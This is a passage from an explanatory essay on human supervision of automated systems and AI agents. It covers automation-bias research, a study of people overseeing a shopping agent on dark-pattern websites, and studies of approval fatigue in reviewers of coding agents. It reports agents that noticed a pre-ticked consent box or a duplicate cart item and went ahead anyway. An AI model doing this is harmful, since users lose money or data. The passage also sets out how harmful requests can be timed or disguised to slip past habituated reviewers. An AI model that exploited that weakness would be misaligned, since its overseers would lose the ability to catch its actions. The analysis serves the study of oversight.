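A difficult task can also narrow where people look. *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* reports that inexperienced pilots landing in strong wind spent more time in stretches of over ten seconds looking only toward the runway, not at their instruments.

Having too little to do is also a problem, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In the late 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a clock-like dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. One possible explanation is boredom, and PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance for designers of road systems, warns against automating so much that users become bored. Another is fatigue, since Joel Warm and colleagues argued in 2008 that watching for rare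 events is hard and stressful work. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed results from studies of drivers in partly automated cars. Some found an unsuitable level of mental load, and others found a level similar to that of ordinary driving.

### Monitoring a system that usually works

The best-known experiment on complacency used the same three jobs, with software monitoring the meters while people handled the joystick and the fuel. Parasuraman and colleagues told their 24 participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any fault it missed. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The software always caught 14 of them (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

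Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to become complacent when the software's reliability stayed constant. They drew on Ellen Langer, of the copying-machine study, who had argued that people form a fixed view of something when they keep meeting it in the same form. The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in every later period the constant-reliability group caught fewer of the faults the software missed. After 40 minutes, the variable-reliability group was catching over 80% of them. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

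Whether the software's constant level of reliability was high or low made no significant difference. This is surprising, because people whose software missed seven of every 16 faults had good reason to watch it. But each of these subgroups was very small, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the full research, which involved 40 people in two experiments. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. This is also evidence against boredom as the cause of the misses, because the people with the least to do performed best.

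Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs, so researchers need to show that people checked less often than they should have. Participants in this study were also told to focus on the other two jobs, and some may have neglected the automation as a result. But everyone had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why constant reliability led to more misses than variable reliability.

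Complacency is a failure to look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied how people use a system's advice and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice even though other information contradicts it. On the lamp page, a person would make an omission error if they overlooked the protection charge because the agent didn't mention it. They would make a commission error if they approved the order because the agent reported a total of £30, even though the page showed £34.99.

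Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. The students with the aid responded correctly far less often. When Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, the crews were just as likely to follow wrong advice (commission errors) and to miss problems the aid didn't flag (omission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because people can learn to question advice, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem when the aid gives no warning.

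In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both result from how people divide their attention. They found the two problems in experts and beginners alike, and argued that neither practice nor instruction reliably prevents them. The reduction in commission errors suggests that this last conclusion is slightly too pessimistic.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

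If people check less when a system does more, a failure should do more harm in a highly automated system. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems from least to most automated and measured how closely this matched the ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

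| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Mental load that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in normal use and worse performance after a breakdown. It was also associated with a lower mental load, although findings varied widely between studies and two found a much higher load.

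The damage appeared to be greatest when systems went from analysing information to choosing actions. In studies that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A GUI agent goes further still, since it both chooses and performs the clicks. That correlation is much less reliable than it looks, though, because only two of the six studies behind the comparison measured performance after a breakdown. The analysis also considered only whether each effect was statistically significant, not how large it was.

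Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, which makes this objection somewhat persuasive for nuclear power stations. It matters less for online shopping, where the supervisors are ordinary people with little training.

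### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples mainly from factories and other industrial plants to argue that these problems follow from the reason for automating. A designer who considers people unreliable replaces them with a machine wherever possible. But the designer can make mistakes too, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

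Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over has had no such preparation, and the situation is likely to be unusual and require more skill than normal.

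Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites Mackworth's work as showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

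Bainbridge argues that if a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision in real time. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and it is unclear how they can do that if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job. She calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that automation can make the difficult parts of the job harder by taking away the easy parts, and that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

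The argument is still influential. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited it across three domains in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, and the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to people who monitor AI agents in office work. But parts of it are too strong. Mackworth's participants got worse after half an hour, but they still caught most of the signals. Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it. A shopper may be slower than an agent at comparing 200 lamps but can still easily see that £34.99 is more than £30.

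Bainbridge was mostly concerned with processes that keep running while the operator thinks. She recommends shutting a process down automatically when doing so is easy and cheap, and says that people without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". An agent on a payment page can usually wait while the user thinks. For now, the user also still knows how to shop. Her argument about skill would apply more strongly to someone who had delegated their shopping for years and no longer knew what shops tend to add at the checkout.

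Even without time pressure, checking takes work. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A supervisor who reads every page as carefully as if she were buying the lamp herself would be safer from the £4.99 charge, but the agent would save her little effort.

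### From cockpits to web pages

The limits on attention should apply to web pages as much as to cockpits. People can read only one thing at a time in either place, and an agent's moving cursor will probably draw the eye as a moving dial does. In the reliability experiment, people caught the fewest faults when the automation was constantly reliable. An agent that handles one honest shop after another without trouble also looks constantly reliable, and a user's first manipulative shop may come after weeks of this.

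The biggest difference between a cockpit display and a manipulative page is that the cockpit's designers want the pilot to find important readings. They may put one in a bad place, but will move it if experiments show that pilots overlook it. An online shop can run the same kind of experiment and keep the layout in which the fewest people find a charge. Aviation research may therefore underestimate how much supervisors miss on manipulative pages, because the faults in a simulator aren't placed where people are least likely to look.

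Cross-checking is also less dependable. In Skitka and colleagues' work, people made commission errors when they ignored information that contradicted the system, so looking at that information would have helped them. A supervisor who doubts the agent's summary has to check it against the shop's own page. If the page falsely states that only three lamps remain, the agent may repeat the claim accurately, and comparing the two will reveal nothing wrong.

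Failures in the simulator experiments were also clear, because a pointer moved away from the centre of its meter or the software stopped working. An agent that leaves the protection box ticked hasn't broken down, so the supervisor gets no signal to take over. To notice a problem, she has to compare the order with what she wanted, and she may not have decided whether she wanted protection. Participants who caught a fault in the reliability experiment saw the pointer return to the centre immediately, but a shopper may not discover the charge until the bank statement arrives, if at all.

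The stakes are usually much lower as well. For most people, spending five minutes checking a £30 order to avoid a possible £4.99 charge would be a poor use of time, and skipping the check might not count as tunneling by Wickens's standard. Checking is more worthwhile if the agent is signing up for a subscription that renews every month, or agreeing to share medical information that the user can't take back.

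## An experiment with people working alone and supervising an agent

In a September 2025 study, Tang and colleagues directly tested what happens when someone watches an agent shop, for which aviation research offers only indirect evidence. They had 22 people do some online tasks themselves and watch an agent do others, on websites that each contained a dark pattern. People avoided more of the dark patterns when supervising, but reported noticing fewer.

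The study's figures show that people supervising an agent fell for dark patterns less often than people working alone. A university news article by Tran, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, wrongly says they fell for them "even more often". Tran may have confused avoidance of dark patterns with awareness of them, which did seem to fall.

### Six agents on their own

Tang and colleagues first built 16 websites in the style of services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each site had one dark pattern and one ordinary task, such as buying paper towels or commenting on a video. They then ran six agents on the sites. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0) that operated the browser through an open-source framework called Browser Use. The other two, Anthropic's computer-use agent and OpenAI's Operator, were designed to operate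 a screen.

All six agents got past the countdown clock, the scarcity and popularity claims, the emotional sales pitch and the shaming button. The four Browser Use agents all left a data-sharing consent box ticked and an extra item in the shopping cart. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. The results give one outcome per agent and task, so they don't show how often the same agent would repeat its behavior.

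The agents seldom recognised the dark patterns they avoided. Most identified three or four of the 16 in their reasoning, and none identified more than six. GPT-4o, for example, avoided the emotional sales pitch because it chose the first item with a reasonable price. Noticing a dark pattern didn't always help an agent avoid it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the ticked consent box but left it ticked, one of them reasoning that it was already checked, "so I don't need to interact with that one". Claude 3.7 also found the duplicate item in its cart and went to the checkout anyway.

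These agents date from early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, but more capable models aren't necessarily harder to manipulate. In *SusBench* (2025), the best agent, which ran on the newer GPT-5, avoided 68.3% of dark patterns, while 29 people avoided 67.5%. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents*, which introduced the DECEPTICON test, found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned for longer.

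### The same people in both positions

For the second phase, Tang and colleagues recruited 22 adults aged 20 to 59 through social media and word of mouth. All but one had a university degree. Each person did eight of the 16 tasks alone, using the personal details of a fictional John Doe, and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers varied the order and the split, so that about half the participants did each task alone and the rest supervised Operator on it. They chose Operator because it was the strongest agent in the first phase, and they didn't want supervisors to seem effective merely by correcting a weak agent.

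To supervise the agent, participants watched a recording of it, with its written plan in one panel and its clicks in the other. They could pause the recording at any time. Letting it run counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement. Using a recording spared participants long waits and showed everyone the same behaviour, but they couldn't tell the agent to untick a box and then carry on.

Most supervisors looked back and forth between the two panels, and some relied on the written plan alone. Supervisors tended to step in when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Otherwise they mostly accepted its choices. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always checked first.

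After each task, participants filled in a questionnaire and explained their decisions in an interview. The researchers hadn't told them the study was about dark patterns, but the questionnaire defined deceptive design and asked whether they had just seen any. From the second task on, most people could probably guess what to look for, so in both conditions they may have been more watchful than ordinary shoppers.

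### How avoidance changed

The table gives the avoidance rates for eight of the 16 tasks, along with the result for Operator by itself. The numbers of people are inferred from the published percentages.

| What the website did | Working alone | Supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked a consent to data sharing in advance (bad default) | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 80.0% (8 of 10) | Asked the user |
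| Worded a consent box confusingly (trick question) | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 81.8% (9 of 11) | Asked the user |
| Made subscribers agree to data sharing (forced disclosure) | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 50.0% (5 of 10) | Asked the user |
| Buried a data-sharing clause in long terms (hidden information) | 20.0% (2 of 10) | 33.3% (4 of 12) | Asked the user |
| Demanded an account before a comment (forced registration) | 40.0% (4 of 10) | 25.0% (3 of 12) | Asked the user |
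| Put an extra item in the cart | 70.0% (7 of 10) | 100% (12 of 12) | Avoided it |
| Made adverts look like search results | 70.0% (7 of 10) | 91.7% (11 of 12) | Avoided it |
| Showed "300+ bought in past month" (social proof) | 100% (11 of 11) | 90.9% (10 of 11) | Avoided it |

Tang and colleagues write that supervisors were less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks. But their figures show that avoidance rose in ten tasks, was 100% in both conditions in four and fell in two. Neither fall means much, because each was a difference of one person. In the social proof task, one supervisor failed and nobody working alone did. With forced registration, four people avoided the dark pattern alone and three while supervising.

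Most of the individual rises are also too small to be reliable. In an exact test, only the bad default task had a gap so large that it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and one such result among 16 tasks could easily be a fluke.

The evidence is stronger when the tasks are combined. People avoided the dark pattern in 127 of 176 attempts (72%) when working alone and in 148 of 176 (84%) when supervising Operator. If supervising made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise less than 1% of the time. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement was due to the people themselves.

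### What the agent contributed

People working alone failed 49 times and supervisors failed 28 times, a difference of 21. Ten of those 21 come from the 11 dark patterns that Operator avoided by itself. A supervisor on those tasks only had to leave the agent alone, so this part of the improvement shows that Operator did better than people on those 11 websites, but it is little evidence about supervision.

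Supervisors still failed twice on those 11 tasks, once with social proof and once with the disguised adverts. Among the reasons for failure, the researchers list two cases in which the supervisor disagreed with the agent and judged wrongly, one because of a popularity claim and one for emotional reasons. If these are the same two failures, the agent had made a sound choice each time and its supervisor overruled it.

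With the other five dark patterns, Operator stopped to ask and the person's decision counted. On average, people avoided these about 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising. They avoided them in 18 of 55 attempts alone and 29 of 55 supervising, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The difference is suggestive, but the same few people made all the attempts.

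The supervisors look more useful compared with having no supervisor at all. If Operator had received an automatic "yes" to every request, it would presumably have gone ahead on all five of these sites, whereas the supervisors stopped it about half the time.

### What counted as avoiding a dark pattern

Participants had almost nothing to lose by skipping a task. They didn't need the paper towels, the personal details weren't theirs, and they were paid $25 an hour regardless of how many tasks they completed. Tang and colleagues report that supervisors often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, and so avoided the dark pattern without identifying it.

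Every website in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so this kind of caution was seldom a mistake. In three tasks (forced disclosure, hidden information and forced registration), skipping was the only way to succeed, and a supervisor who rejected those recordings on sight would have scored perfectly on them. Someone who stops the agent on an honest site goes without something they wanted and gains nothing, so the experiment would have needed some honest sites to separate good judgement from general suspicion.

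The scoring also made two tasks, the bad default and the trick question, easier for supervisors. In both, the published criterion for a person working alone was to untick the box. The trick question began, "Do not leave this box unchecked if you would not like to avoid consenting". It has four negatives, and means that you should tick the box if you want to share your data. A supervisor who couldn't understand it could just object to the agent going ahead. Confusion may also have helped some people working alone, since the researchers list three successes in which it stopped the person from acting.

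On these two tasks, avoidance rose from 9 of 23 attempts (39%) to 17 of 21 (81%). On the three tasks where people in both positions had to skip, it rose from 9 of 32 (28%) to 12 of 34 (35%). With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that smaller rise, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 30. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if supervising helped mainly by making it easier to refuse. Operator's requests for confirmation can't fully explain the pattern, because it made them on all five sites.

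Some of the people who failed may not have been manipulated. The forced disclosure site stated above the "Subscribe" button that subscribers allowed it to share their information. Anyone who read this, didn't mind and subscribed counted as having failed. Among the reasons for failure in people working alone, Tang and colleagues list six cases of no concern about disclosure and one of being willing to trade privacy for a free service. These people might well have agreed if the site had asked them plainly.

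The high scores are equally hard to interpret, because a person could avoid the scarcity claim, the countdown clock or the popularity claim only by buying a product that didn't carry it. Someone who preferred another brand of staples therefore counted as having resisted. Among people working alone, personal preference was by far the most common reason for success, with 47 cases. In 22 cases, they recognised that the provider meant to deceive them. So the perfect scores on urgency and social proof are not evidence that these designs are harmless in real shops.

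### Whether supervisors noticed less

The questionnaire described deceptive design as a website pushing or tricking someone into a choice they wouldn't normally make. Participants reported seeing nothing like that after 59% of the tasks they did alone and 66% of those they supervised. They also rated the pages as less deceptive or covert when supervising. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, meaning that supervisors focused narrowly on the path the agent chose.

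With 22 people answering eight times in each condition, each percentage represents about 176 answers. A simple test divides the gap between the two by the variation that chance alone would produce. Over both conditions together, 62.5% of the answers were "no", which gives

*z = (0.66 − 0.59) ÷ √(0.625 × 0.375 × 2/176) ≈ 0.07 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 1.4*.

Researchers usually look for a *z* of about 2 before they rule out chance. A value of at least 1.4 in either direction would turn up about one time in six even if supervising had no effect on what people noticed. The test treats every answer as independent, although each person gave 16, and an analysis that compared people with themselves might give a somewhat stronger or weaker result. But these figures are not enough to conclude that supervision reduced awareness.

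Even a real drop wouldn't necessarily mean that supervisors paid less attention. They could report only what they saw, and Operator's path through a website often showed them less of it. If Operator went straight to a product without a countdown clock, the clock on another product may have been on screen for a second or not at all. Tang and colleagues' coding of why supervisors succeeded supports this, since it includes 17 cases in which they didn't notice the dark pattern because of the pace of the recording or the limits of the screen.

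The interviews are better evidence of narrowed attention than the questionnaire is. Four participants (P1, P8, P18 and P20) said they had paid attention only to the item the agent selected and had overlooked emotional language or scarcity claims on other products. P9 and P22 inspected only the tab the agent had opened. P7 said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". In total, seven of the 22 participants described looking mainly where the agent went, though the interviewers did not ask all 22 the same question about this.

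Whether the supervisors' narrowed attention was tunneling depends on what they stood to lose by not looking elsewhere. A scarcity claim on a box of staples that the agent isn't buying can't do the user much harm, but missing a better product can. P1 accepted the trash bags the agent had picked, then went back to the website, thought they might be a smaller size and said he wouldn't have chosen them. Supervisors seem to lose some of their ability to compare options. But P1 could have ended up with the wrong bags on an honest website too, and the experiment doesn't show that narrowed attention caused more manipulations to succeed, since fewer succeeded overall.

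A stronger test would place the same trick on the agent's path for some supervisors and off it for others, and use a camera to track where they look. Tunneling should matter most when the page the agent is using contains something important away from the cursor, like the grey price beside the ticked box on the lamp page.

### Mental load and loss of control

Eight participants described switching between the plan and the recording, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent did what it did. P12, for instance, assumed the agent had bought the cheapest product, but wanted confirmation. Tang and colleagues argue that people who were busy interpreting the agent had less attention left for the website, which is plausible because the plan and the page both require reading.

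They also conclude that supervising increased cognitive load, but the evidence for this is weaker. The questionnaire covered the designs, not effort, and participants didn't do a secondary task. Working alone takes effort too. P7 thought that having the agent type would save a lot of time, and P21 expected it to be better at finding things in settings menus. Supervising may have been confusing but still less work overall. The interviews do show that this split-screen display, which several commercial agents used at the time, left more than half of the participants unsure of the agent's reasons.

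Other experiments have found similar problems with displays of an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a computer-use agent missed small but important errors when they had a long list of its steps with summaries in between. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects on some tasks than on others. Both experiments concern the agent's own mistakes, but a supervisor who can't spot those will probably also struggle to spot an unwanted charge the agent accepted.

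The third drawback that Tang and colleagues report is a weaker sense of control. Participants were happy to hand over form-filling and searching, but wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially about money. P1 didn't want any help with shopping, "Because it's my money". In the interviews, participants mentioned 25 times that they wanted the agent to ask them before deciding when it lacked critical information. They also wanted more time to judge whether a choice suited them.

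The feeling of reduced control probably comes partly from the experiment itself, because people watching a recording can only pause or skip it. A live agent that took instructions might cause less of that feeling. The preference about money is more likely to hold outside the laboratory. It also matters for dark patterns, because an agent that picks between several reasonable products without consulting its user, or leaves a default unchanged, makes a choice that the user had no chance to refuse.

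### Habit in people, fixation in agents

Tang and colleagues argue that people comply because of cognitive shortcuts and habit, while agents fail because they fixate on finishing the task and neglect anything that would delay it.

The evidence that shortcuts explain compliance is fairly good. The paper reports that five participants scanned quickly, but it lists six (P5, P7, P9, P11, P19 and P20). They looked for whatever stood out and so missed the clause buried in the terms. P20, for example, looked for any striking mention of data collection and didn't spot one. Skimming is also the most common reason for failure in the researchers' coding of people working alone, with 20 cases among 49 failures, though one failure could have more than one reason.

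The experiment provides much less evidence for habit. The same list contains two cases of habitual agreement and six in which earlier experience led to a false belief. The paper's main example is forced registration, which participants such as P10 accepted as normal practice. Tang and colleagues define this dark pattern as misleading people into thinking that they must register. But on the site they built, the form blocked the comment box until the visitor created an account, so P10 did have to register to comment. The experiment is compatible with habitual compliance, but the cookie studies are better evidence for it.

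The agents' fixation explains some of their failures, such as the ticked box that two of them registered and left, but it isn't the main reason they failed. Tang and colleagues coded 16 cases in which an agent was unaware of the dark pattern and only five in which it noticed the pattern but treated it as irrelevant to the task. Both agents and people failed mostly because they didn't notice the pattern. The explanations from both are uncertain. People gave theirs after the task, and Operator gave its reasons only when the researchers asked at the end. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

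People and agents differed most clearly on the extra item in the cart. Seven of the ten people who did this task alone noticed it and removed it. P20 said they would have "immediately undone that" because they meant to buy one pack, not two. All four Browser Use agents placed the order with the extra item. People seem to be good at catching a result that plainly differs from what they wanted, even if they know nothing about the trick that produced it. But Operator and Anthropic's agent also avoided the extra item, so only some agents in early 2025 had this weakness.

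People and agents also both often avoided dark patterns without being aware of them. Participants working alone avoided 72% of dark patterns but reported seeing deceptive design after at most 41% of tasks, so in at least 31% of tasks they avoided one they hadn't noticed. When they supervised an agent, this happened in at least 50% of tasks. Much of the protection in this experiment was therefore accidental, or came from a general readiness to stop when something looked odd. That readiness could fade as people keep using an agent. The participants had seen only one demonstration and eight short recordings, too little to learn to trust an agent or to tire of checking it.

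## When approving and reviewing an agent's work becomes routine

Users have good reason to read an agent's first permission request, because they don't yet know how often the agent makes mistakes. By the two-hundredth, they have approved 199 requests that looked much the same and may never have regretted one. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who, over time, "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

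Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. Developers who use such agents may answer dozens of permission requests a day, and most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from these developers.

### Why people approve more

Suppose an office manager has an agent that orders supplies and asks her before each purchase. In January she reads every request, but by June she approves nearly all of them at a glance. She may have become habituated and stopped taking in what the requests contain, as people do with security warnings. She may have learned that the agent buys the right things, in which case approving more often is the right response to the evidence. Or she may have taken over a colleague's work and, with forty requests waiting at five o'clock, not have time to read them all.

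Her approval rate could be the same in all these cases, but the risk would differ. If she is habituated, she will probably approve an order for 500 chairs unless the request looks different from the usual ones. If she trusts the agent for good reason, she may miss that order too, but such orders will be rare, and she should start reading again after she misses one. If she is overworked, she will catch more when the queue shrinks. A researcher therefore can't tell from her approval rate alone whether her supervision has got worse. They would also need to know how good the requests were and how many bad ones she approved.

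### When skipping a request looks sensible

Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, the harm takes an hour to put right, and reading a request properly takes two minutes. Then

*expected loss from not reading = 60 minutes ÷ 200 = 0.3 minutes*.

Reading a request takes two minutes and saves an average of 0.3 minutes, so it isn't worth the time. Reading all 200 requests would take 400 minutes and prevent one hour of repairs, assuming the reader spotted the harmful one. Reading would save time only if more than one request in 30 were harmful, or if the harm took more than 400 minutes to repair.

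This is decent reasoning about honest mistakes if the numbers are right. They may well be too low, because someone who doesn't read requests learns about a harmful one only if the damage becomes visible.

This reasoning fails when someone chooses where to place the harmful request. The rate of one harmful request in 200 then no longer depends only on the agent, because someone who profits from the harm can change it. If manipulators know that people start reading at one in 30, they can make one request in 31 harmful. The expected loss rises to 1.9 minutes per request, more than six times what it was, but skipping still looks sensible.

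They can also put harmful requests where the reviewer is least likely to look, without changing how often they occur. If the office manager reads the first 20 orders from any new supplier and then checks less closely, a supplier who knows this can fill 20 orders honestly and add a service charge to the 21st. If she reads only requests that mention a payment, the supplier can put the charge in the terms of a free trial. Harmful requests may still be one in 200 over the year, but they will be concentrated among the ones she skips.

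Shops also have little reason to avoid making supervisors suspicious. A shop that adds a hidden charge keeps the whole £4.99, while any suspicion it causes affects every shop the agent visits.

### Rising approval of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed people who review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. Each submission is a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can approve, send back for changes or simply comment on. The researchers selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests. Together, these people completed 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, and the researchers put each person's reviews in order.

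| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and line-by-line comments fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, which chance can't plausibly explain. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Even in the latest tenth, however, about half of the reviews were comments with no verdict, so these reviewers weren't approving everything.

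The median time between a submission and its review grew 3.5-fold, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time the request spent waiting, so it doesn't mean people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a likely reason, which would suggest that reviewers were under pressure from their workload. But they found almost no relationship between how long a request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

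In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward all code. Yu and colleagues conclude that the whole pattern fits habituation under a growing workload better than it fits justified trust alone.

### Whether the agents had improved

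The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The fall in approval of human code is consistent with such an improvement, because improving agents would also have begun to outperform people. Programmers may have given agents the routine jobs and kept the difficult ones, which would lower their own approval rate.

Yu and colleagues' main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. They argue that someone with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weak because a comment usually records a fault the reviewer found, so better code would get fewer comments even from someone reading every line. A person with good reason to trust the agent might also sensibly read less, as the two-minute example shows.

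Their other checks help a little. The typical submission didn't get smaller, although a submission of the same size can be easier to judge. Among people who had reviewed the work of several agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. That suggests the reviewers changed, unless all three agents improved together. Experience also predicted approval better than the date did, but the two increase together for any one person, and they are hard to separate when the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

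Selection is a less likely explanation for the rise itself, because Yu and colleagues compared people with their own earlier behaviour. Losing strict reviewers wouldn't have made the others more approving. But the 400 were only 16% of the reviewers in the data, and people who disliked agents' code may have given up before their tenth review. Project members may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would improve the submissions even if the agent didn't improve.

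In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of habituation in 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. Habituation should have made the comments vaguer and more repetitive, but variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and how often comments asked for something all stayed flat. Average length barely changed either. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but the ones they wrote were as substantial as before. This would happen if they approved some submissions with little scrutiny and read others properly, and also if they read everything and found less to criticise.

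The researchers found that each reviewer's style drifted in a different direction, which might only mean that the reviewers moved on to different code. Shifts in approval also tended to come before shifts in how specific the comments were. A project that monitored its reviewers' language for early signs of carelessness would therefore probably notice it too late.

The two studies give good evidence that reviewers approve more of agents' work as they gain experience, but can't establish why. Establishing that would require counting the faults in the code the reviewers approved.

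### A planted command

An experiment can avoid this problem by making the request harmful on purpose. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

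Better agents can't explain this decline, because the command was always dangerous. Habituation and tiredness could explain it, but if the command's timing wasn't random, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. About five in six testers missed the command even early in the session, before the study's own prompts could have worn them down much. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work. Others may not have cared, since the files weren't theirs.

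Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users are evidently willing to refuse when they have an opinion about what is being requested. The 97% is harder to interpret, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands and deserve approval. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

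### What developers report

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. When asked how they handled requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

The interviewees described all three causes of rising approval. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that they "stopped caring". Others relaxed after the agent had done well several times, as did 31.8% of those surveyed. Another had three hours to deliver something, read nothing, and shipped the result once it worked.

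Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference. An agent that learns from its user would make this mistake if it took 50 hurried, inattentive approvals of advertising cookies as a standing instruction to accept them.

People did pay more attention to requests that looked risky. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain wider powers, and nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a good way to limit accidents, but a manipulator can exploit it by making requests look low-risk, and even a request to read a file can expose a password.

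Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about reviewing code and about approving actions, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could explain. Someone who reads code carefully can therefore still miss an action whose effects never appear in the code.

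Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Similarly, people who encounter dark patterns without an agent can be aware of them and still not avoid them.

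People reported these habits themselves, and they probably forget many of the requests they barely read. "At least one of seven types" is also an easy threshold to meet, and approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it may be reasonable. The clearest sign of pressure in the survey is that half the developers admitted sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

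### When approval goes wrong

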